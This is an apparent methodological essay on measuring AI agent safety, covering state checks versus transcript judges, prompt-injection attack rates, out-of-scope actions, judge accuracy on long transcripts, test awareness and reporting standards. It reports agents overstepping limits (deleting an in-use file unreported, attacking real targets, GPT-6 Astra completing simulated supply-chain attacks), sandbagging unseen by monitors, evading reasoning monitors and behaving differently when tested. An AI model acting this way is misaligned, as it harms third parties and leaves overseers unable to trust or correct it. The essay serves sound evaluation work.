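After a run, an evaluator can check which files exist in the test environment, which records have changed and which messages went out. A short program usually does this, and it gives the same result every time. Alternatively, a judge can read the transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, and sometimes its reasoning.

The two methods can disagree. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from tests by the security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several software teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A state check that measures only free space would pass this run, but a judge that finds in the transcript that the file was in use would fail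 it.

A small change to the case reverses the verdicts. If the agent deletes the file with a script that doesn't print any names, the judge may see nothing wrong, while a program that compares the files in use before and after the run will catch the deletion. Other failures divide up as follows:

| What the agent does | State check | Judge reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file with a script that prints nothing | Detects it if the check covers that file | May miss it |
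| Tries to email a customer list, but the message bounces | Misses it, because nothing changed | Detects the attempt |
| Changes a record and later restores it | Misses it if the check compares only start and end | Detects it |
| Notes that an action is forbidden and does it anyway | Detects the action only | Detects both if the log includes the reasoning |
| Gives the user a false account of its work | Misses it unless someone compares the account with the state | Detects it if the log shows what really happened |

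An exact check can confirm that an agent succeeded but miss how it did so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agents had to recover a password hash, a scrambled form of a password, from a simulated company network. A program can verify the hash exactly, and two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. But a misconfigured router had let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This made the test easier than its designers had intended, which checking the hash alone couldn't have revealed. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* also summarises a July 2026 investigation that found cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

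An evaluator who has the resources to use both methods should do so, and have people read the runs where the methods disagree. The state check also needs to be tested on runs whose outcome is already known.

Refusals need their own category, because an agent that does nothing will pass every check for harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with the work. Counting those refusals as clean runs would have grouped them with runs in which the model did the work without sabotaging it.

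### Instructions planted in documents and web pages

An attacker who can't talk to an agent directly can hide instructions in something it will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the company's customer list. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent acts on the instruction. A state check works well here when the instruction has a definite effect, such as a message sent to a particular address.

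The usual metric is the best-of-K rate, counted over scenarios instead of goals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent and the cases equally hard, the rate with 100 attempts would have been 99%.

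Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.2% against Claude Opus 5 after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. The rates after 15 attempts were 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark, again from Gray Swan, contained 1,130 attacks but only 28 scenarios. Results within a scenario are probably similar, so the uncertainty is larger than the number of attacks suggests.

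iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that Gray Swan published in December 2026, also for 15 attacks. The rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Opus 5's earlier 2.0% would have put it ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan may have left it out, but the attacks may also have changed, since the changelog of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions version 2.0 of the benchmark. Without the version, the two figures aren't comparable.

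It is also unclear how many attempts OpenAI's figures are based on. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores of 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct attacks. The indirect score means a failure rate of 2.87%, which would be worse than Opus 5's if it came from 15 attempts and much worse if it came from one.

It also matters whether the target system includes its safeguards. In a test of Opus 5 with a web browser, The Space Lab reports a success rate of 3.70% for the model alone and no successes in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If the scenarios are independent, a true rate of about 2.3% could still produce no successes in 129. The safeguards probably help, but this result doesn't establish how much.

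All of these rates also depend on how good the attacks are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness evaluations, and that it trained a model to find stronger attacks. A near-zero rate on a fixed set of attacks may therefore mean only that the set is out of date. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, plants instructions in long office tasks and uses programs to verify consequences such as stolen data. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker gives that model a rate of 2.5%.

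### Actions outside the authorised scope

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. The out-of-scope action rate is the share of runs in which the agent does at least one thing it isn't authorised to do. To measure it, an evaluator first has to write down what the agent is authorised to do, which is easy to get wrong.

In July 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. The evaluation comprised 122 runs, using seven models and two simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The agents had live internet access to download tools, but nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it. The institute considers this a possible contributing cause. Most people would say that attacking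 strangers is out of scope even if the prompt doesn't mention it, but labellers would need a rule for less obvious cases, such as creating an account on a public website.

The evaluator also has to choose whether to count actions or runs. OpenAI reports two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have come from one run or two. Counting actions gives more weight to a run that went badly wrong, while counting runs treats that run the same as one with a single small breach. The evaluator also needs to count attempts and completed actions separately.

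UK AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results in September as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The prompt asked the agent only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Language models simulated the entire environment, so no action had a real effect. UK AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to measure what the model would attempt without them.

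Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The environment existed only as text written by other models, so there was no independent state for a program to check, and the verdicts depend on reading the transcripts.

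Ambiguous authorisation may explain part of Astra's rate. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning showed that it thought the reply was probably automated. A test with a clear "no" as the reply would have been easier to interpret. But ambiguity can't explain the whole rate, because Astra still occasionally completed attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway.

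The zero for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from fewer runs. If there had been 20 runs, for example, the true rate could still have been 14%, more than twice the figure for Sol.

OpenAI's own tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one of OpenAI's simulations produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about 0.06%, hundreds of times lower than 29.2%.

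Both results can be right, because neither is a general rate of disobedience. UK AISI looked for one kind of behaviour in situations where earlier models had gone wrong, while OpenAI counted many kinds across a much larger set of tasks. The totals also don't show differences between kinds of failure. Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials such as passwords. A company that wants to use Astra for security testing should give more weight to UK AISI's result, and one that wants help with office work should give more to OpenAI's.

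### Clean runs in a row

If an agent completes 98% of its runs without a failure, and runs are independent, the chance that 50 runs in a row are clean is

$$0.98^{50} = 0.36$$

An agent that handles 50 jobs a day would therefore get through a whole day without a failure only about one day in three.

The chance of a long series of runs without a failure depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose an agent always fails on one in 50 kinds of job and never on the others. If a customer picks one job at random and repeats it 50 times, the chance that every run succeeds is 98%. If the customer picks each of the 50 jobs at random, the chance is 36%. An evaluator needs to run each task repeatedly to tell whether failures are independent.

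With $n$ runs of a task, of which $c$ were clean, an unbiased estimate of the chance that $k$ runs are all clean is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If four of a task's five runs are clean, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only clean runs, so the estimated chance that two runs are both clean is 60%. Squaring the 80% would give 64%, which is slightly too high on average. The evaluator averages the pair-based estimates over all tasks. This method can't estimate the chance for more runs than each task had, so estimating it for 50 runs from five requires assumptions about how failure rates vary.

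Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat uses 25 scenarios and, as Faisal reports, repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The 0.8% figure is less certain, because the model may have cheated in only a few runs and 25 scenarios cover a small part of what agents do.

Runs also differ in length. In the password-hash test, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If two such agents each had an independent 2% chance of misbehaving in any hour, the faster one would complete a run of median length without misbehaving 73% of the time, and the slower one 42%. Customers experience the rate per run, but the rate per hour shows whether one agent behaves worse or just takes longer. An evaluator should also report how many runs never finished, because leaving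 them out can hide failures if agents that misbehave are more likely to crash or run out of time.

### Failures over several turns

Scoring a conversation requires a rule for combining its turns into one verdict. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, a model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate, according to Business Standard. The judge has to see the earlier turns to apply such a rule properly. A judge that sees each turn alone will pass all three pieces of the phishing message, because the failure appears only when they are combined.

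The network company Cisco compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models in a study published in May 2026. It used 30,090 single-turn prompts and 1,456 conversations. These are some of the attack success rates in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
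| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova Micro looks almost twice as easy to break as Grok in single-turn tests, but Grok is nearly three times as easy to break in conversations. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the rate at which it broke in conversations to 43.5%, so a report that doesn't state this setting could be wrong by a factor of two.

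Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97, so the 8.5-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the study.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that all three Amazon models were harder to break in conversations than with single prompts. This is a reason for caution about what causes the gaps between single-prompt and multi-turn results. An attacker with five turns has more chances than one with a single prompt, and the two sets of attacks may differ in quality. To isolate the effect of conversation, an evaluator could compare one five-turn conversation with five separate single-prompt attempts at the same goal.

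The failure rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's tracker counts each user message in its public contests as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in one failure has a failure rate of 10%. If the whole conversation counted as one attempt, the rate would be 100%.

### How well judges grade long transcripts

Most published error rates for judges, including those behind HarmBench and JailbreakBench, come from single responses, so we can't assume they apply to a transcript that spans several hours. Eiras and colleagues showed that a judge can miss harmful content when enough harmless text surrounds it. An agent's transcript often contains one bad action among hundreds of ordinary ones, so a judge may well miss more harm there than in a single response.

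Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors, the automated systems that watch agents at work, mostly missed it. This kind of failure is especially hard to detect because the transcript may contain no forbidden action. An evaluator would have to know how well the model could have done.

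Access to the agent's reasoning helps only while the reasoning is informative. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, but this finding comes largely from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade them. The finding doesn't show that the model does so unprompted.

Human labels are also much harder to get. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the password-hash test used 73.1 million tokens. Even if only 1% of that was new text, one person would need about 37 hours to read it at 250 words a minute. UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Labellers who rely on such a tool can still miss whatever it doesn't flag.

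Splitting the transcript into short parts makes each part easier to grade, but false alarms add up over the parts, as they do over repeated attempts. The judge will also miss failures that span more than one part. The judge could instead list suspicious actions with their positions, and people could read the steps around each one before counting it as a failure.

To measure how much the judge misses, an evaluator can take transcripts that people have already checked and insert a known out-of-scope action near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. If the judge finds 95 of 100 near the end but only 60 of 100 in the middle, the judge's TPR depends on position. The inserted actions should include subtle ones, such as a single changed setting, because using only obvious ones would overstate the judge's TPR. The evaluator can use the original transcripts to measure the FPR for whole runs.

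### When the model recognises a test

A model that notices it is in a test may behave differently from how it would in use. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $r$ of runs, fails at rate $a_1$ in those and at rate $a_0$ in the others. The measured rate is then

$$m = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

If the model recognises 80% of the test runs as tests and never fails in those, a measured failure rate of 2% means that it fails in 10% of the runs it mistakes for real use. More runs would narrow the interval around the 2% but wouldn't move the estimate closer to 10%.

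A model that believes its environment is simulated may also attack more readily than it would in a real one, because it may think the attack can't hurt anyone. UK AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September test, so the 29.2% could overestimate or underestimate real behaviour. The institute considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same things outside a simulation. The July incident, in which other models acted against real targets, makes this more plausible.

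Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In an experiment UK AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. Developers have begun to report on the problem. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

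Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for $r$, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Discarding those transcripts doesn't solve the problem, since the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. A better approach is to write two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one with details from real work, and assign them at random. A difference in failure rates shows that the signs matter, but the lack of one is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests or neither.

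Experts disagree about how much evaluators can still learn from these results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, agrees that results are hard to extend beyond the tested settings. But he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. If so, models are less likely to coordinate deception across many tests, but a model could still behave better in a single run because it noticed signs of a test.

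## What a report must contain and what published standards ask for

Most readers of a robustness report can't repeat the evaluation, so they need enough detail to decide how far to trust it. For example, models sometimes mention during a run that they may be in a test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to report such remarks alongside the results and discuss how the remarks might affect the results.

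### The contents of a minimum report

A report should begin with its main claim. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The claim that one attack had a higher success rate than another in a particular test is descriptive. The claim that the attack would also do better on new requests is inferential, and needs an uncertainty interval and a sample that represents those requests. The claim that the attack is better, or that a product is safe, is evaluative, and also needs an argument that the attack success rate measures the right thing. Many papers prove a descriptive claim and then state an evaluative one in the abstract.

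The success criterion comes next, in full. The labelling guide belongs with it, because the rulings on borderline cases are part of the definition.

Readers need the name and version of the prompt set, the rule for selecting any subset, and the split between development and final testing. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. This split suits tests of what a model can do, where finding good prompts takes much of the work, but it wastes data when measuring a failure rate. With 500 requests, reserving a quarter for the reported result leaves 125, and a measured failure rate of 10% would have a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 17%. Using all 500 would narrow the interval to roughly 8% to 13%. The network adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share,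 so a robustness evaluator can keep that set small.

The report should give the target system's version, system prompt, decoding settings and filters, the dates of the test, and the company that hosted the model. Hosts may run the same model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context, which can change its behaviour without any visible error. The network recommends comparing a small early run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. If the evaluator switched off safeguards, the report has to explain why, since the result then describes the model rather than the product.

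For each attack, the report should give the budget, K, and what the attacker could see. Chouldechova and colleagues' definition of an attack method adds three details that papers often omit: the system, prompts and judge used to develop it. If any of these is the same in the final test, the attack can look stronger than it is.

A report must describe the judge in as much detail as the target system, including its exact version, prompt, settings and cut-off. Gao's paper prints the whole rubric in its appendix and discloses that the judges saw only the first 512 tokens of each response. Without that disclosure, readers would not know that a model would have passed if it opened with a long disclaimer and put the harmful part after that point.

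The labelled sample is the evidence for the judge's accuracy. The report should state how many responses people labelled, how the evaluator drew them, how often the labellers agreed, and the judge's TPR and FPR for each combination of target system and attack. It should also give the raw rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction, with an interval for each rate. A reader who doubts the error rates can use the raw rate to redo the correction with different ones.

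Beyer and colleagues point out that measuring over-refusal takes only one response per harmless request, so even a team with little computing power can use a large sample. The difficulty is finding requests that are clearly harmless. They contrast "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" with a request for help writing an email that resembles phishing, supposedly to understand the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want its model to refuse the second. A company can settle such cases in its own policy, but a public benchmark that compares several developers should leave them out. Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest or using part of a newer set, CoCoNot, which has 1,306 comparable examples.

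Finally, the evaluator should keep the full logs. The International Network asks for the target system's logs, the judge's logs, the exact code version, and labels that separate debugging runs from final ones. With these records, someone can later apply another judge, calculate the rate for a smaller K or compare two systems request by request.

Some logs contain text that nobody should publish. Instead of publishing such text, Gao released code that downloads the benchmark's harmful text from its original source, but also withheld the individual human labels and released only totals. Releasing a list of response numbers and labels would have let others recalculate the results without exposing harmful text.

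The evaluator should fix as much of this as possible in advance. The network describes it as best practice to preregister a study, which means agreeing on its objectives and methods before collecting data. In a robustness test, preregistration would stop a team from choosing K or the judge's cut-off after seeing which values make the result look best.

### An example with invented numbers

The company testing its chat product for fraud could fit the main facts on one page. The figures in this example are invented, and the ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

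| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Failure rate on new fraud requests of the same kind, for this version only |
| Success criterion | A usable fraudulent message, even with a blank for the link; labelling guide attached |
| Prompts | 100 for development and 500 for the result, drawn at random from one pool |
| Target system | Version released on 2 November 2026, product's own system prompt, filters and default settings |
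| Attack | Random changes to the request, 100 queries each, developed on the 100 development prompts with a different judge |
| Judge | Prompted model, fixed version, whole response, one verdict each; prompt attached |
| Human labels, first responses | All 60 flagged and 140 random unflagged; two labellers, 94% agreement |
| Judge's error rates, first responses | TPR 87% (66% to 95%), FPR 4% (2% to 6%) |
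| One-shot rate, raw | 12.0% (9% to 15%) |
| One-shot rate, corrected | 9.7% (7% to 13%) |
| Best-of-100 rate, raw | 82% (78% to 85%) |
| Best-of-100 rate, confirmed by people | At least 34% (30% to 38%) |
| Unmodified requests, best of 100, confirmed | At least 11% (8% to 14%) |
| Over-refusal | 24 of 300 harmless requests, 8% (5% to 12%) |
| Logs | All responses and verdicts kept; verdicts published without the text |

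The corrected one-shot rate comes from the first response to each of the 500 requests. Labellers confirmed 42 of the 60 flagged responses and found 2 real failures among the 140 unflagged ones. Those 140 stand for 440, so the estimated number of failures is

$$42 + 440 \times \frac{2}{140} = 48.3$$

which is 9.7% of 500. The wide interval for the TPR comes from having found only two missed failures.

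For the best-of-100 rate, the judge flagged at least one response for 410 requests. People read up to five flagged responses per request and confirmed a failure for 170 requests. This is a minimum because there may be failures among the responses they didn't read. Even so, the attack does more than repetition alone, which achieved about 11% with the same number of attempts.

The figures 9.7%, 12%, 34% and 82% all describe the same product under the same attack, and a less careful report could have presented any one of them as "the attack success rate".

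### Where researchers' recommendations differ

Beyer and colleagues are mainly concerned with noise from small samples and undocumented settings in published results, Chouldechova and colleagues with rates that measure different things, and Gao with the judge. Their advice is mostly compatible, and a report like the one above would satisfy most of it. Their recommendations conflict or leave gaps in a few places.

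Researchers disagree about which requests to test. Beyer and colleagues argue that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, and that robustness research should measure how hard it is to make a model deviate from what its developer intended. Since nobody can write a separate dataset for each developer, they want public datasets to contain only content that most or all developers consider harmful. AdvBench aimed for this but still includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Chouldechova and colleagues say the criterion can instead come from one company's policy or from a law, with experts judging whether a response violates it.

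The better choice depends on the claim. A shared set of obvious harms allows fairer comparisons between developers, but it could miss most of what a bank or a hospital needs its product to refuse. Such organisations need their own criteria and prompts, and can add a public set for comparison.

Gao recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall on labelled responses from the same data, giving a precision-corrected ASR next to the raw one, trying at least one attack on the judge that leaves the harmful text intact, and preferring a dedicated classifier. The precision correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which missed few failures. Multiplying its ASR of 53% by its precision of 0.835 gives 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most failures, the correction lowers the ASR from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the human figure. Gao acknowledges that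 the correction doesn't fix low recall.

Gao's list of recommendations also leaves out confidence intervals, which Beyer and colleagues consider essential. For example, the precision of 0.889 for Qwen2.5-3B comes from 16 correct flags out of 18, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.65 to 0.99. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that intervals are needed but warn that these describe only sampling variation.

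Gao prefers one dedicated classifier, while the International Network suggests that evaluators may want several judges or several rubrics. Both approaches still need human labels. A sensible compromise is to name one judge for the headline rate before the test, rescore the stored responses with another, and use human labels to decide between them.

### Anthropic's guidance

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published "Building strong safety evaluations", a set of recommendations for designing, running and reporting tests.

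Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, not just what a model can do. Anthropic also recommends pairing measurement specialists, who decide how to sample and score responses, with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good answer is. Such pairing would have helped with the prompt sets whose supposedly harmful requests turned out to be harmless.

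Anthropic also argues that a refusal can be a failure. A model that declines every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test while leaving a person in crisis without support. On biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and leave out operational details. An ASR doesn't measure this kind of help, because a bare refusal and a helpful, safe answer both count as zero. An evaluator would need a second score for how well the response served a legitimate need.

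Anthropic gives similar advice in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Applicants should define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, cite the evidence for that definition and admit where evidence is lacking. They should also count harm and over-refusal as failures.

Anthropic favours long conversations for testing, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Ryan also reports that, after incidents in its evaluations, the company temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. These precautions are sensible, but they change the test. If a model had internet access in an old evaluation but not in the new one, a lower failure rate could result from the lack of access.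 The report should therefore describe the environment and any monitoring that could interrupt a run.

Anthropic recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the configuration so that others can reproduce the result. This closely matches the academic advice, but a developer that follows it still chooses its own tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observes that the companies that build the models still do much of the testing themselves, and that these assessments need independent scrutiny where possible.

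### Official guidance

The US standards agency NIST released a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST intends it for voluntary use by technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems. NIST asked commenters which of the practices were established and which were only emerging, so the draft was not a settled standard.

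The International Network's best-practice document followed in July 2026 and explicitly builds on the NIST draft, so the two aren't independent evidence of a consensus. NIST (2026) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted network members and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the center's own efforts.

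The International Network's document gives more detail on judges. When a program cannot verify the answer to a test item, an LLM judge with a detailed rubric may score the output, and the evaluator should validate the judge's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. The document also mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to improve reliability. It recommends running each item several times and documenting how the evaluator combined the results. Results should come with standard errors or intervals.

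The document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes red-team testing (including automated tests of refusals), tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Robustness evaluators can use its advice on judges, logs and uncertainty, but it doesn't recommend an attack budget.

The network's advice on comparing models also needs a correction when failures are rare or responses differ in style, because the same judge can make different errors on two systems, as with Systems A and B. The network states that using the same criteria, rubrics and graders ensures that evaluators compare the outputs themselves. This is true of the criteria, but using the same judge doesn't guarantee it. A representative sample of both systems' responses reveals the problem only if the evaluator calculates each system's error rate separately.

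The network's advice on version numbers would help with security benchmarks that change over time. The major number changes when an evaluation's design changes significantly, the minor number changes for additions or adjustments, and a third number changes for bug fixes. If every report of Gray Swan's injection results had included a version number, readers could have seen which results came from the same test.

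Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network's summary. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. In a robustness test, an evaluator probably can't demonstrate internal validity without checking the judge, or reproducibility without disclosing the attack budget. But the three terms don't specify how many labels are enough or how long an attacker should keep trying, so two developers could run very different tests and both claim to comply.

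NIST has also been working on more general documents. In 2025 it published an outline for a standard on testing AI systems. It described this as an overarching framework to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, which is the subject of the ISO/IEC 42119 series. A later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until 6 October. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own needs. This helps a company find out whether a system suits its purposes, but organisations with different needs would design different tests, so their results wouldn't be comparable.

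Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, estimates uncertainty with generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. NIST applied them to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and reports that in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The approach could suit robustness tests well, because they also have goals of unequal difficulty and several responses to each goal. NIST's three benchmarks have answer keys, so an evaluator who relies on an LLM judge instead would have to add the uncertainty from the judge's errors.

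This table compares the guidance on three points. "Asks for" means a recommendation, since none of these texts is binding.

| Guidance | Does it fix the attack budget? | Does it ask for a check of the judge? | Does it ask for uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | No, but they name varying budgets as a cause of unfair comparisons | Yes, about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence | Yes |
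| Chouldechova and colleagues | No, but the evaluator must define the conditions | Yes, the judge must follow the success criterion | Yes, though intervals alone aren't enough |
| Gao | No | Yes, against human labels and with an attack on the judge | Not among the four recommendations |
| Anthropic, as Ryan reports | No budget mentioned | Yes, against human experts | Yes |
| International Network | No, red-team testing is out of scope | Yes, on a representative sample | Yes |

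Published standards agree most on the need to check the judge. An evaluator who follows all five rows would report an honest failure rate, but another who also follows them could get a much higher rate by using ten times the attack budget.

### Shared suites and software

A shared test suite can settle choices that written guidance leaves open. The industry consortium MLCommons does this with its jailbreak benchmark. Beyer and colleagues welcome the consortium's AILuminate as an effort to build larger safety datasets.

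An earlier attempt, *HELM Safety*, came from Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University in 2024. To fill gaps in what developers reported, they combined five existing benchmarks on risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and ran them on 24 models. Their table of earlier results shows that 13 of the 24 had no published result on any of the five benchmarks, and none had results on all five. Only three, all from OpenAI, had an up-to-date result on HarmBench.

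Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same HELM Safety tests on every model and published the results. They contrast this with a report in which the UK's AI Safety Institute evaluated five models without naming them. But the HELM Safety tests range from 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests to 58,492 questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, so their scores have very different margins of error. HELM Safety also uses only 321 of the 510 HarmBench prompts, so readers need to know which version a "HarmBench" score comes from.

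The International Network recommends shared software such as Inspect and Moonshot, which sends prompts to models, handles errors, stores logs and includes many public benchmarks. Using it avoids many of the mistakes teams make when they write their own code, and makes tests easier to repeat. Teams still have to choose a suitable budget and check whether the judge is accurate on a new attack.

Shared code can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. Beyer and colleagues found faulty filters on attack strings in the widely used GCG implementations in nanoGCG and HarmBench, so teams that used either could agree with each other and all report inflated rates. The report therefore needs to give the exact version of the code as well as the name of the tool, so that readers can tell which results a later bug fix affects.

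## Why agreement on a protocol is difficult

Published guidance doesn't settle which requests every developer should test or how long an attacker should keep trying, partly because developers want different behaviour from their models.

### Disagreement about what is harmful

HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some developers never tried to stop their models from doing this, so the models may copy text or code even when nobody attacks them. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's requests ask for copyrighted text, and two models each fail on 10% of the other requests. The first model's developer forbids copying, and the model also fails on 10% of the copyright requests. The second model's developer allows copying, and the model complies with all of them. The ASR is then 10% for the first model and 28% for the second, and the whole difference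 comes from the developers' policies.

Differences between cultures and legal systems add to the problem. For example, insulting a monarch is a crime in some countries and ordinary political speech in others. Even within one country, what a model should allow depends on the product. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, gives the example of a dating or companion app, which may allow sexual role play that would be out of place elsewhere.

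The usual response is to test only content that nearly all developers prohibit, as Beyer and colleagues recommend. Scale AI tried this with 1,000 human-written prompts and sorted harmful responses into two levels. "High harm" covered content that almost anyone would object to, such as hate speech, while "low harm" covered disputed content, such as conspiracy theories and graphic violence. Only high harm counted towards the ranking. This excludes most disputes, but someone still has to decide which responses count as high harm.

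Schwinn and colleagues suggest measuring each kind of harm separately instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity into one score. A reader could then ignore the copyright result when assessing a developer that allows copying.

### Objectives that a program can check

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues went further and proposed tests that avoid the question of harm. They argue that researchers have confused deciding how a model should behave with measuring how hard it is to make the model depart from that behaviour. To measure this difficulty, researchers can choose any behaviour, including one that is easy to check.

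One of their examples is a narrow dataset of explicit instructions to use slurs, because a program can search the responses for slurs. Another is measuring how much an attack raises the probability of an affirmative reply, which needs no judge. They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The attack succeeds if the model reveals the key.

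The key test removes several sources of error. If the key is a long random string, a model will practically never produce it by accident, so false alarms don't add up over many attempts as they do with an imperfect judge. Nobody has to read harmful text or agree on what counts as harm. Failed attacks are also easier to interpret, because researchers planted a working input and therefore know that the search missed it.

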